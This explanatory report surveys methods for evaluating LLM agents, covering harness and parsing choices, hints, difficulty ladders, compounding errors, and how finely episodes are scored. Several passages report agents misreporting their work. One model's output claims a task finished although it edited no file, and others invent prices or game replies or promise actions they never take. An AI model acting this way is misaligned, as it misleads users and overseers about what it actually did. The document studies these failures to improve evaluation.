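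A *looser parser* accepts more forms of reply, such as a Taboo clue without the word "CLUE:". This is the right fix when the harness was at fault. When the model ignored a clear instruction, a looser parser removes instruction-following from the test, which may be a mistake if other software will later have to read the model's output. It also breaks comparison with older results. When Beyer and colleagues corrected some of clembench's parsing and scoring rules between 2023 and 2024, they warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. One version of GPT-4 fell from 60.9 to 51.1 between two runs, while the small model OpenChat 3.5 rose from 19.7 to 23.6. New puzzles may also explain part of these changes.

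*Constrained output* prevents format errors rather than tolerating them. The harness may give the model a tool for submitting an action, or block any text that doesn't fit the required form. TALES needed such a tool for strong models. Without one, several recent Claude models often wrote a command and then invented the game's replies and their own later moves. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of 1,100 replies from Claude Opus 4.8. On matched games, the model averaged 38.9% with the tool and 5.3% without it. With the tool, it ranked sixth on the whole suite.

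Cui and colleagues decided against having the harness pick out the first command and ignore the rest, because they considered that a fix for particular models. They regard the tool as a standard part of an interface. The distinction is small, especially in a suite designed to avoid structured interfaces, but the tool barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, which could already play without it. This suggests that the tool gives little help with the games themselves.

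Constraining the format could have prevented many of AgentBench's database failures, but it does not prevent invalid actions. A household agent can still write a correctly formatted command that the environment does not allow. To prevent that, the harness has to list the permitted actions, which gives the model a hint.

*Hints* can have a large effect. Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the ten TextWorld games, giving it the kinds of information that other benchmarks put in their prompts.

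| Information added to the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Command templates and facts about how the game works | 28% |
| Command templates only | 32% |
| Every valid command at each step | 39% |

A player can get the templates by typing "help", so adding them to the prompt removes the need to look for them. No player can get the list of valid commands inside the game, and providing it turns an open task into a choice between options. In the middle two rows, the prompt with more information unexpectedly scored lower, but with one small model and ten games, a gap of four points probably means little.

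Cui and colleagues argue that hints compress the differences between models, making weak models seem closer to the strongest ones. On TextWorld this is almost certain to happen, because the best models already score 100 without help and any gain for Qwen3-8B narrows the gap. With the full list of commands, the gap fell from 82 points to 61. However, the experiment covered only one model, so it can't show how much hints compress scores on harder games, where strong models also have room to improve.

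A test of planning should make its other demands easy, and giving the model the right commands does that. Hints like these can also reveal differences between models that would otherwise all score zero. They do the most harm when one benchmark includes them and another doesn't, but readers compare the scores as if the games were the same.

*Worked examples* show the model a correct exchange before it starts. They explain the required format without relaxing it, but they may also demonstrate a strategy, and in one τ-bench harness they revealed actual test tasks. They also don't always work. AgentBench's prompts usually included a simple example to improve formatting, so the failure rates in the table mostly show how often models failed even with an example.

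### Setting up the gate

An evaluator can combine these checks into a short procedure to run before the main test.

The evaluator first rules out a broken harness by running a strong model for a few episodes of every game and language, reading the rejected replies, and looking for games that every model fails. The evaluator should make any parser repairs at this stage and apply them to all models.

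The entry test should use the same harness, language and reply format as the main test, but require none of the skill the main test measures. Simon Says is a good pattern because the environment specifies every move. The entry test's episodes should be as long as the main test's, since a model that manages three turns may not manage 30.

The cut-off should follow from that length, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing the main results. For example, if one bad reply ends an episode and the evaluator wants a model to complete 90% of 20-turn episodes, the model can make an error in only about 0.5% of its replies. To be 95% confident of that, the evaluator would need to see about 570 replies without an error, or 29 full episodes. This is quick in a text game, but in a slow environment the evaluator may have to accept a less certain result. The evaluator can also run the main test on a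 few models that fall just below the cut-off, which is too strict if they do well.

Models that fail should stay in the report, because silently leaving them out would make the test look easier than it is. They should appear in a separate table with their entry score, their played rate and the most common reason for failure. They should not get a zero for the main skill, because the test has not measured it. If a remedy lets a model play, the model's new score should go in a separate column that names the remedy, next to the scores of some stronger models given the same help.

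## Finding where small models stop

An entry test such as Simon Says gives a single cut-off. A ladder of tasks, in which each level adds one new demand, can show which demand stops a model. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) builds such a ladder to help companies decide which parts of an agent's work they can give to a small, cheap model. It tests GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, over 16,542 scored runs.

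### A ladder of 30 tasks

The ladder has six tiers with five tasks each. All the tasks use the same eight tools. These search, look up and compare records in a small invented database, list options, check constraints, calculate values and submit a decision. Nothing in the environment changes between runs, and the agent has no access to files or the web.

The first tier tests plain instruction-following without tools, and the second requires one tool call. The third feeds the output of one tool into the next. The fourth adds branching, so the agent's next action depends on what it has just found. The fifth requires the agent to combine several sources and recover when they conflict. The last requires a long plan that satisfies the same constraints throughout. The step limit rises from one in the first tier to ten in the last.

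A run passes only if the final answer, the submission and the sequence of tool calls are all correct, and the agent does nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that does not exist. The harness reads calls only from the model's built-in tool-calling interface and ignores any that the model writes as ordinary text. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran a preliminary check and excluded models that could not use this interface.

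Each task comes in five wordings, and each open model ran every wording five times, for 125 runs per tier. GPT-5 had at least 45 runs per tier. The table gives pass rates in percent and the smallest open model that met each of two thresholds.

| Tier | Average of 16 open models | Best open model | GPT-5 | Clears 60% | Clears 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 72 | 100 | 80 | 0.6B | 4B |
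| One tool call | 72 | 96 | 98 | 1.7B | 3B |
| Two-tool chain | 57 | 84 | 82 | 2B | None |
| Branching | 23 | 59 | 51 | None | None |
| Combining sources | 13 | 36 | 42 | None | None |
| Long planning | 2 | 16 | 10 | None | None |

A model clears a bar only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval does. Ministral 3B passed 88% of the single-call runs, with an interval of 82–94%, so it clears 80%. Ministral 8B and Qwen3-14B each passed 84% of the two-tool chains, but their interval starts at 78%, so they don't clear it. The rule makes it harder for a model to get credit through luck. It also counts against GPT-5, which clears 80% only on single tool calls. GPT-5's interval on chains is wide, from 71% to 93%, partly because it had fewer runs.

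The intervals are probably too narrow. Karmakar and Chatterjee set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output each time, so repeated runs tend to be the same. Five tasks in five wordings make 25 different prompts per tier, each worth 4% of the score. Of the 96 scores for open models, 85 are multiples of 4%, as they would be if all five repeats of a prompt usually agreed. In that case, Ministral 3B's 88% amounts to 22 successes out of 25, with an interval of about 70–96%, which extends below 80%. Even this wider interval accounts only for new wordings of the same five tasks, and different tasks could move the scores further.

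The drop between two-tool chains and branching is large enough to be credible despite this problem. The average open model falls from 57% to 23%, and no model scores above 60% on branching or any later tier. It is less certain that branching itself causes the drop, because a single badly designed task can lower a tier's score by 20 points.

GPT-5's score on the first tier may be an example. All nine of its failures came from one task, summarising an incident, where it paraphrased the source in technical terms that did not match the grader's keywords. Such a grader can be too strict with a model that paraphrases, even if it is fair to models that copy the source. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the harness was not at fault because smaller models passed the same task, but those passes don't rule out this problem. The open models' apparent lead over GPT-5 on instructions depends on this task.

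### When size misleads

Parameter count is a poor predictor of the tier at which a model stops. Ministral 14B scored below Ministral 8B on every tier. It passed 24% of runs on single tool calls and 28% on chains, while the 8B model passed 84% on both. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 4 billion parameters, was the best open model at combining sources.

Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of the single-call runs but only 16% of the two-tool chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that the drop comes from the template that converts tool calls and results into text for the model. This is plausible because the model must read the first tool's result before it makes the second call, so a template that garbled results would ruin most chains but do little harm to single-call tasks. Running the same tasks with a corrected template would test this. Until then, the 16% is weak evidence that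 the model cannot plan two steps.

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, found a related problem in models without built-in tool calling, such as Gemma 3. These models often wrapped their calls in extra formatting or wrote them in the wrong structure, so their scores depended on skill at writing calls as well as skill at the task.

In a second study, *Herding CATs*, Agostino and D'Souza (2026) found equally irregular effects of size. They ran 22 models of 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on 115 practical tasks, such as handling files and searching the web, with up to five retries. Qwen3.5-2B completed 63% and Gemma3-27B 57%. The researchers attribute such differences between families to how well developers trained each family to use tools. Larger models within a family did not always do better, although the researchers write that scores always rise with size. Qwen3-4B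 completed 73% of the tasks and Qwen3-8B 65%, and Qwen3.5-2B did slightly better than Qwen3.5-4B.

Even so, size matters at the bottom. Qwen3.5-0.8B completed only 10% of the tasks, and in *AgentFloor* the 0.27B model failed every run.

### One sentence that changed a score from 0 to 5

Karmakar and Chatterjee then tried four changes to the setup to see what was holding models back. The clearest result came from a long planning task where the agent assembles a set of purchases. Ministral 8B failed it in all five runs. In its trajectories, it made the right tool calls but then wrote its answer as text instead of calling the tool that submits a decision. When the researchers added a sentence saying it must call that tool, it passed all five.

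The original score of zero therefore came from a missed step in the protocol, not from poor planning. The same sentence did not help Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which failed before they had anything to submit. One task and five runs can't show how many other zeros have such a simple cause.

Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's success rate on the same purchasing task from one in nine to four in nine. The task takes about eight calls, so a limit of ten leaves little room for mistakes. On the other nine tasks in the two hardest tiers, GPT-5 never used the extra steps.

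On two-tool chains, switching off reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's pass rate by 12 percentage points but lowered Qwen3-14B's by 12 and Qwen3-8B's by 9. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the trajectories that the smaller models needed reasoning to work out the chain, while the largest could already produce it without reasoning and, with reasoning on, used up its output on unnecessary steps.

The fourth change was a prompt that told the model to plan first, then act, then submit. It lowered the overall score of all four models that received it, by 5 points for Gemma 4 26B, 6 for Qwen3-32B, 14 for Nemotron 4B and 33 for Ministral 8B. The prompt told models not to call any tools while planning. Ministral wrote a plan as instructed, but then gave a written answer without starting to act. A harness that imposes a procedure on every model can therefore lower scores, though a differently worded planning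 prompt might have worked better.

### Equal totals, different failures

Gemma 4 26B scored 60.0% overall on matched runs, and GPT-5 scored 59.6%. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −4.0 to +5.1 points, within the 10-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Gemma cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5 per completed task when it ran on a Mac.

Their failures on long planning were very different. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each way.

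| Result on long planning | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10 | 0 |
| Stopped early after two or more successful calls | 39 | 23 |
| Planned but made at most one call | 24 | 0 |
| Completed only part of the task | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of steps | 8 | 41 |
| Called a tool that does not exist | 0 | 36 |

When GPT-5 failed, it had usually stopped before reaching the step limit, so raising the limit would rarely help. Gemma often ran out of steps, but it also tried to use tools that did not exist, and more steps might only lead to more of these errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest showing Gemma a template for the tools, but did not test this.

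These percentages depend on how the researchers sorted the failures. They put each failed run in the first category that fitted and checked for invented tools before the step limit, so some of the 36% may also have run out of steps. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, has a stronger version of this problem. Its grader stopped at the first error. For 89.4% of failed tool calls, that error was that the grader could not recover valid JSON, the structured text that contains the call, so it never checked whether those calls also had the wrong tool or values.

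GPT-5 was the only frontier model with enough runs for a detailed comparison. Newer models have since overtaken it, so its 10% on long planning does not show what the best models can do now. The study also had no human players, so it is unclear how many of the harder tasks a careful person would pass.

### Why a small difference per step becomes a large one

The steep fall along the ladder is partly due to errors compounding over many steps. An agent with accuracy *p* on each step completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ* if its errors are independent and it never repairs them. With an accuracy of 0.99, the probability of completing 100 steps is only 0.37.

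| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | Almost 0% | About 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | About 693 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that an agent completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

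*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

When *p* is close to 1 and *s* is one half, *H* is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage. Raising *p* from 0.98 to 0.99 increases *H* from about 34 steps to about 69, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps.

The same arithmetic can make smooth progress look like a threshold. Suppose a family has five models, and each has half the per-step error rate of the next smaller one, from 20% down to 1.25%. On a 20-step task they would score about 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. In a test with ten episodes, the smallest model would have about a 90% chance of failing every one and would then seem to lack the ability altogether.

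This can explain only part of the drop in scores on *AgentFloor*'s branching tasks. The step limit is four for a chain and six for a branching task. If the actual number of steps grew in the same proportion and accuracy per step stayed the same, Gemma 4 26B, which scored 72% on chains, would score 0.72^1.5, or 61%, on branching. It scored 59%. Qwen3-14B, which scored 84% on chains, would score 77%, but it scored 16%. Something besides the extra steps must have made the branching tasks harder for Qwen3-14B.

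Scores fall more with task length in some kinds of work than in others. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. The models' average score, with credit for completed parts, fell from 0.90 on the shortest group of software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing.

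### Measuring execution alone

A low score on a long task may come from poor planning, missing knowledge, or mistakes in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the third cause. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to work out the new total.

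They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, kept the total right through 15 turns less than half the time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have done so 86% of the time. Larger models kept the total right for more turns, even though the small models had all the knowledge the task needed.

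When Sinha and colleagues asked the models only to look up a number or only to add two numbers, they stayed nearly perfect over many turns. The models slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of the state while doing something else.

Format errors were a smaller cause, affecting around a tenth of replies for most models and more for Qwen3-8B, which tended to write the whole sum instead of just the answer. One bad reply spoils the episode, so even at this rate format errors probably explain some of the decline in the models most prone to them.

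The experiment also showed that accuracy per turn does not stay constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

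Errors therefore tend to come in groups, and the simple formula can be too optimistic about long tasks. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a sharper fall in a task where the agent follows a hidden chain of links, inspecting one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts with eight links. From that, the formula would predict 76% with 16 links, but the model succeeded in 13%. The published percentages suggest only about 15 attempts at each length, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

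The formula can also underestimate how well an agent will do, because it assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. A coding agent can run the tests and try again, but a model doing Sinha and colleagues' task can't tell that its total is wrong. They acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks. For evaluators, the main lesson is that a model may fail a long task even when it knows exactly what to do, so failure alone is not evidence of poor planning.

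Newer models can handle many more words in a single turn if they reason before answering. When Sinha and colleagues tested this, no model that answered directly could handle more than six words with 80% accuracy. Among the models that reasoned first, GPT-5 handled 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432.

### Are the jumps real?

Researchers had argued about sharp thresholds before agents became common. Some reported *emergent abilities*, which small models seem to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that most of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers.

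Their argument starts from the probability *p* that a model gets one token, a short piece of text, right, which they assume rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has *L* tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, its expected score is about *pᴸ*, which stays near zero and then rises steeply as models grow. If the researcher instead counts the wrong tokens in the same answers, the expected number is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls smoothly.

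Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition problems. Under all-or-nothing scoring, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that the small models' accuracy was above chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

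Some jumps remain even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance on two sets of exam questions still rose sharply once the models' prediction error in training fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

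For agents, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument works well when a model completes the episode and the grader ignores partial success, but less well when a protocol error ends the episode. In the arithmetic tests, every model wrote a complete answer, so the researchers could rescore all of it. If an agent's format error ends the episode at step two, there are no later steps to rescore.

To see the difference, suppose several models attempt a ten-step task. They would all do every step correctly but differ in how often they write a valid reply. The last column assumes the environment ignores an invalid reply and moves on to the next step.

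| Valid replies | Complete all 10 steps | Average steps before the first invalid reply | Average valid steps if the episode continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.5 | 9.9 |

The score rises less suddenly when the grader gives credit for completed steps than when it counts only passes. But between the first and third rows, the score with step credit still grows almost sixfold, while the share of valid replies less than doubles. The evaluator must change what the environment does after an error, as well as how the grader counts, to remove the rest of the curve. Even then, a model that never calls a tool will score zero under every grading rule, however many episodes it runs. That threshold is real, but it concerns the protocol rather than the skill the test is supposed to measure.

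*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) made this kind of change. When a model made a tool call that the interface did not allow but whose meaning was clear, the harness either rejected the call or carried it out. In a version with all the tools merged into one, carrying out such calls raised success by 69 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and 38 for Qwen3-4B. These models had often chosen a suitable action but called it by the wrong name. The effect varied widely, and sometimes rejecting the call and letting the model try again worked better.

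Other evidence suggests that format errors don't explain every failure. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested constrained output on tool calls. The constraint raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. It changed nothing for two models whose calls were already all valid.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Any minimum model size for an agent soon goes out of date. Simon Couch, who works on coding agents for the programming language R, has repeatedly given models the same small task since December 2025. The agent has to find a few lines of code in a project, move them into a new function and call that function from the original place. Each model gets ten attempts. An attempt passes if the agent has edited the right file and the project's tests still succeed. The first condition is needed because the tests would also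 succeed if the agent did nothing.

| Date | Models | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Qwen 3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 3.1 24B | 0 each |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen 3.5 35B | 9 each |
| September 2026 | Granite 4.2 8B | 8 |
| September 2026 | Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 |
| September 2026 | LFM 2.5 2.6B, Granite 4.2 3B, Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | 0 each |

In *Local models are not there (yet)* (2025), Couch reported that none of the three models he could comfortably run on his laptop ever passed. Mistral described the change without calling any tools, GPT-OSS got the format of its tool calls wrong and stopped, and Qwen wrote the new function but never used it. A larger model, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, passed seven times but was too big for the laptop unless heavily compressed.

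Four months later, *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026) reported nine passes for each of two new models. Both have more total parameters than the three that failed, but use only 3 to 4 billion per token, which makes them fast enough for a laptop. By September, according to *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (2026), an 8B model passed eight times and a 9B model six times.

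The models with 4 billion parameters or fewer still scored zero, and most of their failures came before the coding itself. Qwen 3.8 4B Distill never called a tool. Granite 4.2 3B made 68 calls, none of which edited a file, yet its output usually stated that the task was finished. LFM 2.5 made 165 calls and kept mixing up two file names that differ only in that one has a hyphen where the other has an underscore.

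With ten attempts, a score of 80% has a 95% interval of about 49–94%, so the test can't rank the 8B and 9B models, though it can separate either of them from a model that scores zero. One task is also a narrow basis for a claim about coding. Couch points out that GPT 5.4 passed only five times with its reasoning set to minimal, which doesn't make it worse than Granite. The September models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form on the laptop, while the December models ran on a hosted service, so conditions differed between the rounds.

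Training can also move the threshold without changing a model's size. *AgenticQwen* (2026) trained an 8B model to use tools and raised its average score on a set of agent tasks from 23.8 to 47.4. Compression can move the threshold the other way. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three small models at six levels of precision and found that the agent performance of all three collapsed between 3-bit and 2-bit, though they failed in different ways. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will work on a laptop should therefore test the compressed version that will run there.

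## Choosing how finely to score an episode

Three small models scored zero on Couch's coding task, although they failed in quite different ways. A finer score could distinguish between them, but it takes more work to build and adds errors of its own. Evaluators have five main options, from coarse to fine.

| Score | What it needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A checker for the final state | How close a failed episode came, and how a successful one got there |
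| Pass on every one of *k* attempts | The same checker and *k* times as many episodes | Nearly all differences between weak models |
| Milestones reached | Subgoals that someone has written and checked for each task | Progress by a route the author did not expect |
| Progress score | A solver that finds the shortest solution from any state | What the agent has learned but not yet used |
| Per-step validity | An environment that reports invalid actions | Whether the valid steps were any use |

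### What zero successes can mean

Pass-or-fail scoring suits a buyer who wants to know how often a model completes the task, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends success rate as the headline figure. Pass-or-fail scoring works badly when a model never succeeds.

Suppose a model fails all 50 episodes of a test. If its true success rate is *p* and the episodes are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. To find the highest rate that would still produce 50 failures at least 5% of the time, we solve

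(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.058

An agent that fails all 50 episodes could therefore have a true success rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives nearly the same answer. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. In Couch's test, which gave each model ten attempts, the upper limit for a model with no successes is 26%.

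Two models that both score zero may have quite different success rates. If one succeeds in 0.1% of episodes and the other in 4%, the better one has about a 13% chance of failing all 50 episodes. An evaluator would need 299 failures in a row to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on a model's success rate below 1%. Repeated attempts at the same tasks, as in *AgentFloor*, provide less evidence than attempts at different tasks.

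The usual error bar does not show this uncertainty. It is calculated from √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of episodes, so it has no width when every episode fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible when the success rate is near 0 or 1. For no successes in 50 episodes, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1%, a little wider than the range calculated above because it allows for error in both directions.

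A strong model's zero may instead mean that the task is broken, as Anthropic warns.

### Passing every time

A support agent should handle the same refund request correctly every time. *Pass^k* measures this consistency as the chance that an agent passes a task on all *k* attempts, while *pass@k* is the chance that it passes at least once. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt passes three in a row only 42% of the time.

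That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each of the retail tasks in τ-bench. It passed 79% of attempts, 92% of tasks at least once and 58% of tasks every time. If it had the same 79% chance on each task, it would have passed about 99.8% of tasks at least once and 39% every time. So GPT-5 must have almost always passed some tasks and almost always failed others.

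*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) found the same pattern on 555 customer service and sales tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three runs and passed 78.2% of the tasks in all three, compared with the 63% expected if all tasks were equally hard. It passed 480 tasks in each of two runs, but 15 tasks that it passed in the first run failed in the second, and 15 that failed in the first passed in the second.

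For weak models, pass^k makes the floor problem worse. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each task would pass all three attempts at a task less than 1% of the time.

### AgentBoard's milestones

Giving credit for parts of a task spreads weak models out. An early and influential attempt came from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, who tested language models on nine kinds of task, including housework, text adventures, web shopping and spreadsheets. They broke most tasks into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, the agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Their progress rate after step *t* is

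*r*ₜ = the highest value so far of (number of subgoals that the current state satisfies) / *K*

where *K* is the number of subgoals. Opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25. For tasks with a natural measure of closeness, such as the similarity between a spreadsheet and its correct version, they used that instead.

Ma and colleagues wrote the subgoals by hand because the models of the time could not do it reliably. To check the metric, four of the researchers rated 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was above 0.95 on every task. But the raters belonged to the team that designed the metric, so outsiders might have agreed with it less.

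The models are long out of date, but two weak ones illustrate what the finer score adds.

| Task | Llama2-13B progress | Llama2-13B success | Mistral-7B progress | Mistral-7B success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adventures | 3.2% | 0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Planning games | 4.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Spreadsheets and to-do lists | 29.3% | 0% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Web shopping | 63.5% | 10.8% | 68.2% | 13.9% |
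| Average of all nine tasks | 18.9% | 2.1% | 24.6% | 3.9% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that Mistral is generally better than Llama, a difference barely visible in the success rates alone. But about 60% of the gap in average progress comes from two tasks, science experiments and database queries. Llama is slightly ahead on spreadsheets and to-do lists.

Comparing the two scores can also reveal a specific fault. On database queries, CodeLlama-34B made more progress than CodeLlama-13B (60.0% against 52.5%) but succeeded less often (13.3% against 25.0%). The larger model often did the work and then failed to issue the command "finish".

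Success is sometimes a more sensitive measure than progress. In web shopping, GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B were three points apart on progress (76.5% and 73.3%) but 17 points apart on success (39.0% and 21.9%). Most models could find a product that met some of the customer's requirements, but meeting all of them was harder.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends milestones to conversations with a simulated user. A language model judges which subgoals the agent has met, and one of the measures takes the best progress from *k* attempts. Like pass@k, that measure reflects the agent's best attempt, which may be much better than what most customers will see.

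### Progress as remaining distance

If a program can calculate the distance *d* from any state to the goal, nobody has to write subgoals. An agent that starts at state *s*₀ and stops at *s*<sub>T</sub> has covered *d*(*s*₀) − *d*(*s*<sub>T</sub>). Dividing by the distance it had to cover gives

progress = 1 − *d*(*s*<sub>T</sub>) / *d*(*s*₀)

The score is 1 at the goal, 0 if the agent ends no closer than it began, and negative if it ends further away.

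The result depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a corridor has 11 cells in a row, and the agent starts on cell 5, facing right. The goal is cell 11, just behind a locked door, and the key is on cell 1. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick up a key in its cell, and open a door in front of it if it has the key.

The shortest solution from the starting position takes 20 actions: turn round (2), walk to the key (4), pick it up (1), turn round again (2), walk to the door (9), open it (1) and step through (1).

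| Where the agent stops | Tiles left | Progress in tiles | Actions left | Progress in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, without the key | 1 | 0.83 | 25 | −0.25 |
| On cell 1, holding the key | 10 | −0.67 | 13 | 0.35 |
| At the door, holding the key | 1 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.90 |

An agent at the door without the key is close to the goal in tiles, but further away in actions than when it started, because it has to go all the way back. Counting tiles also penalises the agent that has fetched the key, which, unlike the agent at the door, has done something useful. For this reason, *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), a study of mazes with locked doors, reports progress in actions.

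Counting actions requires a solver that searches over everything that affects the solution, including the agent's position, the direction it faces, what it carries and which doors are open. This is practical in a small maze. On a website or in a conversation with a customer, evaluators usually can't calculate the shortest solution, so they use milestones instead.

Scoring with a solver that has access to the whole map also gives an agent no credit for gaining information. If a key is in one of ten drawers and the agent has searched the nine empty ones, it can infer where the key is. The solver's count used the key's location from the start, so it may show the agent no closer to the goal than before.

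### Valid steps and useful steps

The most fine-grained score in common use is the share of steps that the environment accepts as valid. It takes little extra work to compute, because the environment already has to detect invalid actions. It helps identify models that struggle with the interface, but it is a poor guide to anything else. In Ma and colleagues' tests, 58% of Llama2-13B's actions were valid, compared with 44% of Mistral-7B's, although Mistral made more progress. Vicuna-13B had a higher share of valid actions than text-davinci-003 (69% against 59%) but succeeded about a quarter as often.

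Deciding whether a valid step was also a good one is much harder. An evaluator with a solver can check whether the step reduced the remaining distance to the goal, but a step that didn't, such as opening a drawer that turns out to be empty, may still have been sensible.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

An agent can get full marks on any of these scores even if it reaches the right state in an unacceptable way. Suppose a customer phones a bank about an unauthorised payment, and two agents file identical disputes. The bank requires written confirmation, and US rules oblige it to tell the customer so and give an address. Only one agent gives the customer this information, but both pass a check of the database.

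*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a benchmark that grades outcome and procedure separately. It has 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, such as banking and insurance. Fixed rules check requirements such as the order of events, and a language model judges those that depend on wording, such as not making misleading promises. Of 840 runs across seven models, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required procedure.

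| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini look almost equal on outcomes, but GPT-5.4 was far more likely to follow the rules as well. The difference between GLM and DeepSeek is less certain, because their 95% intervals overlap (15–30% and 8–21%).

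Cao and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-bench. They counted a success only if the agent also followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. By this standard, 27% to 78% of the original successes failed. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their ranking. Mistral-Large-3 often invented details such as prices. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something after the customer agreed, then never made the tool call.

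An evaluation that checks the agent's procedure still needs to check the final state. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was fine, and it had made the required calls in the right order. Only the state check caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across 16 systems, about a tenth of runs on tasks with a check on the agent's replies (650 runs) passed that check but did not pass the full set of checks.

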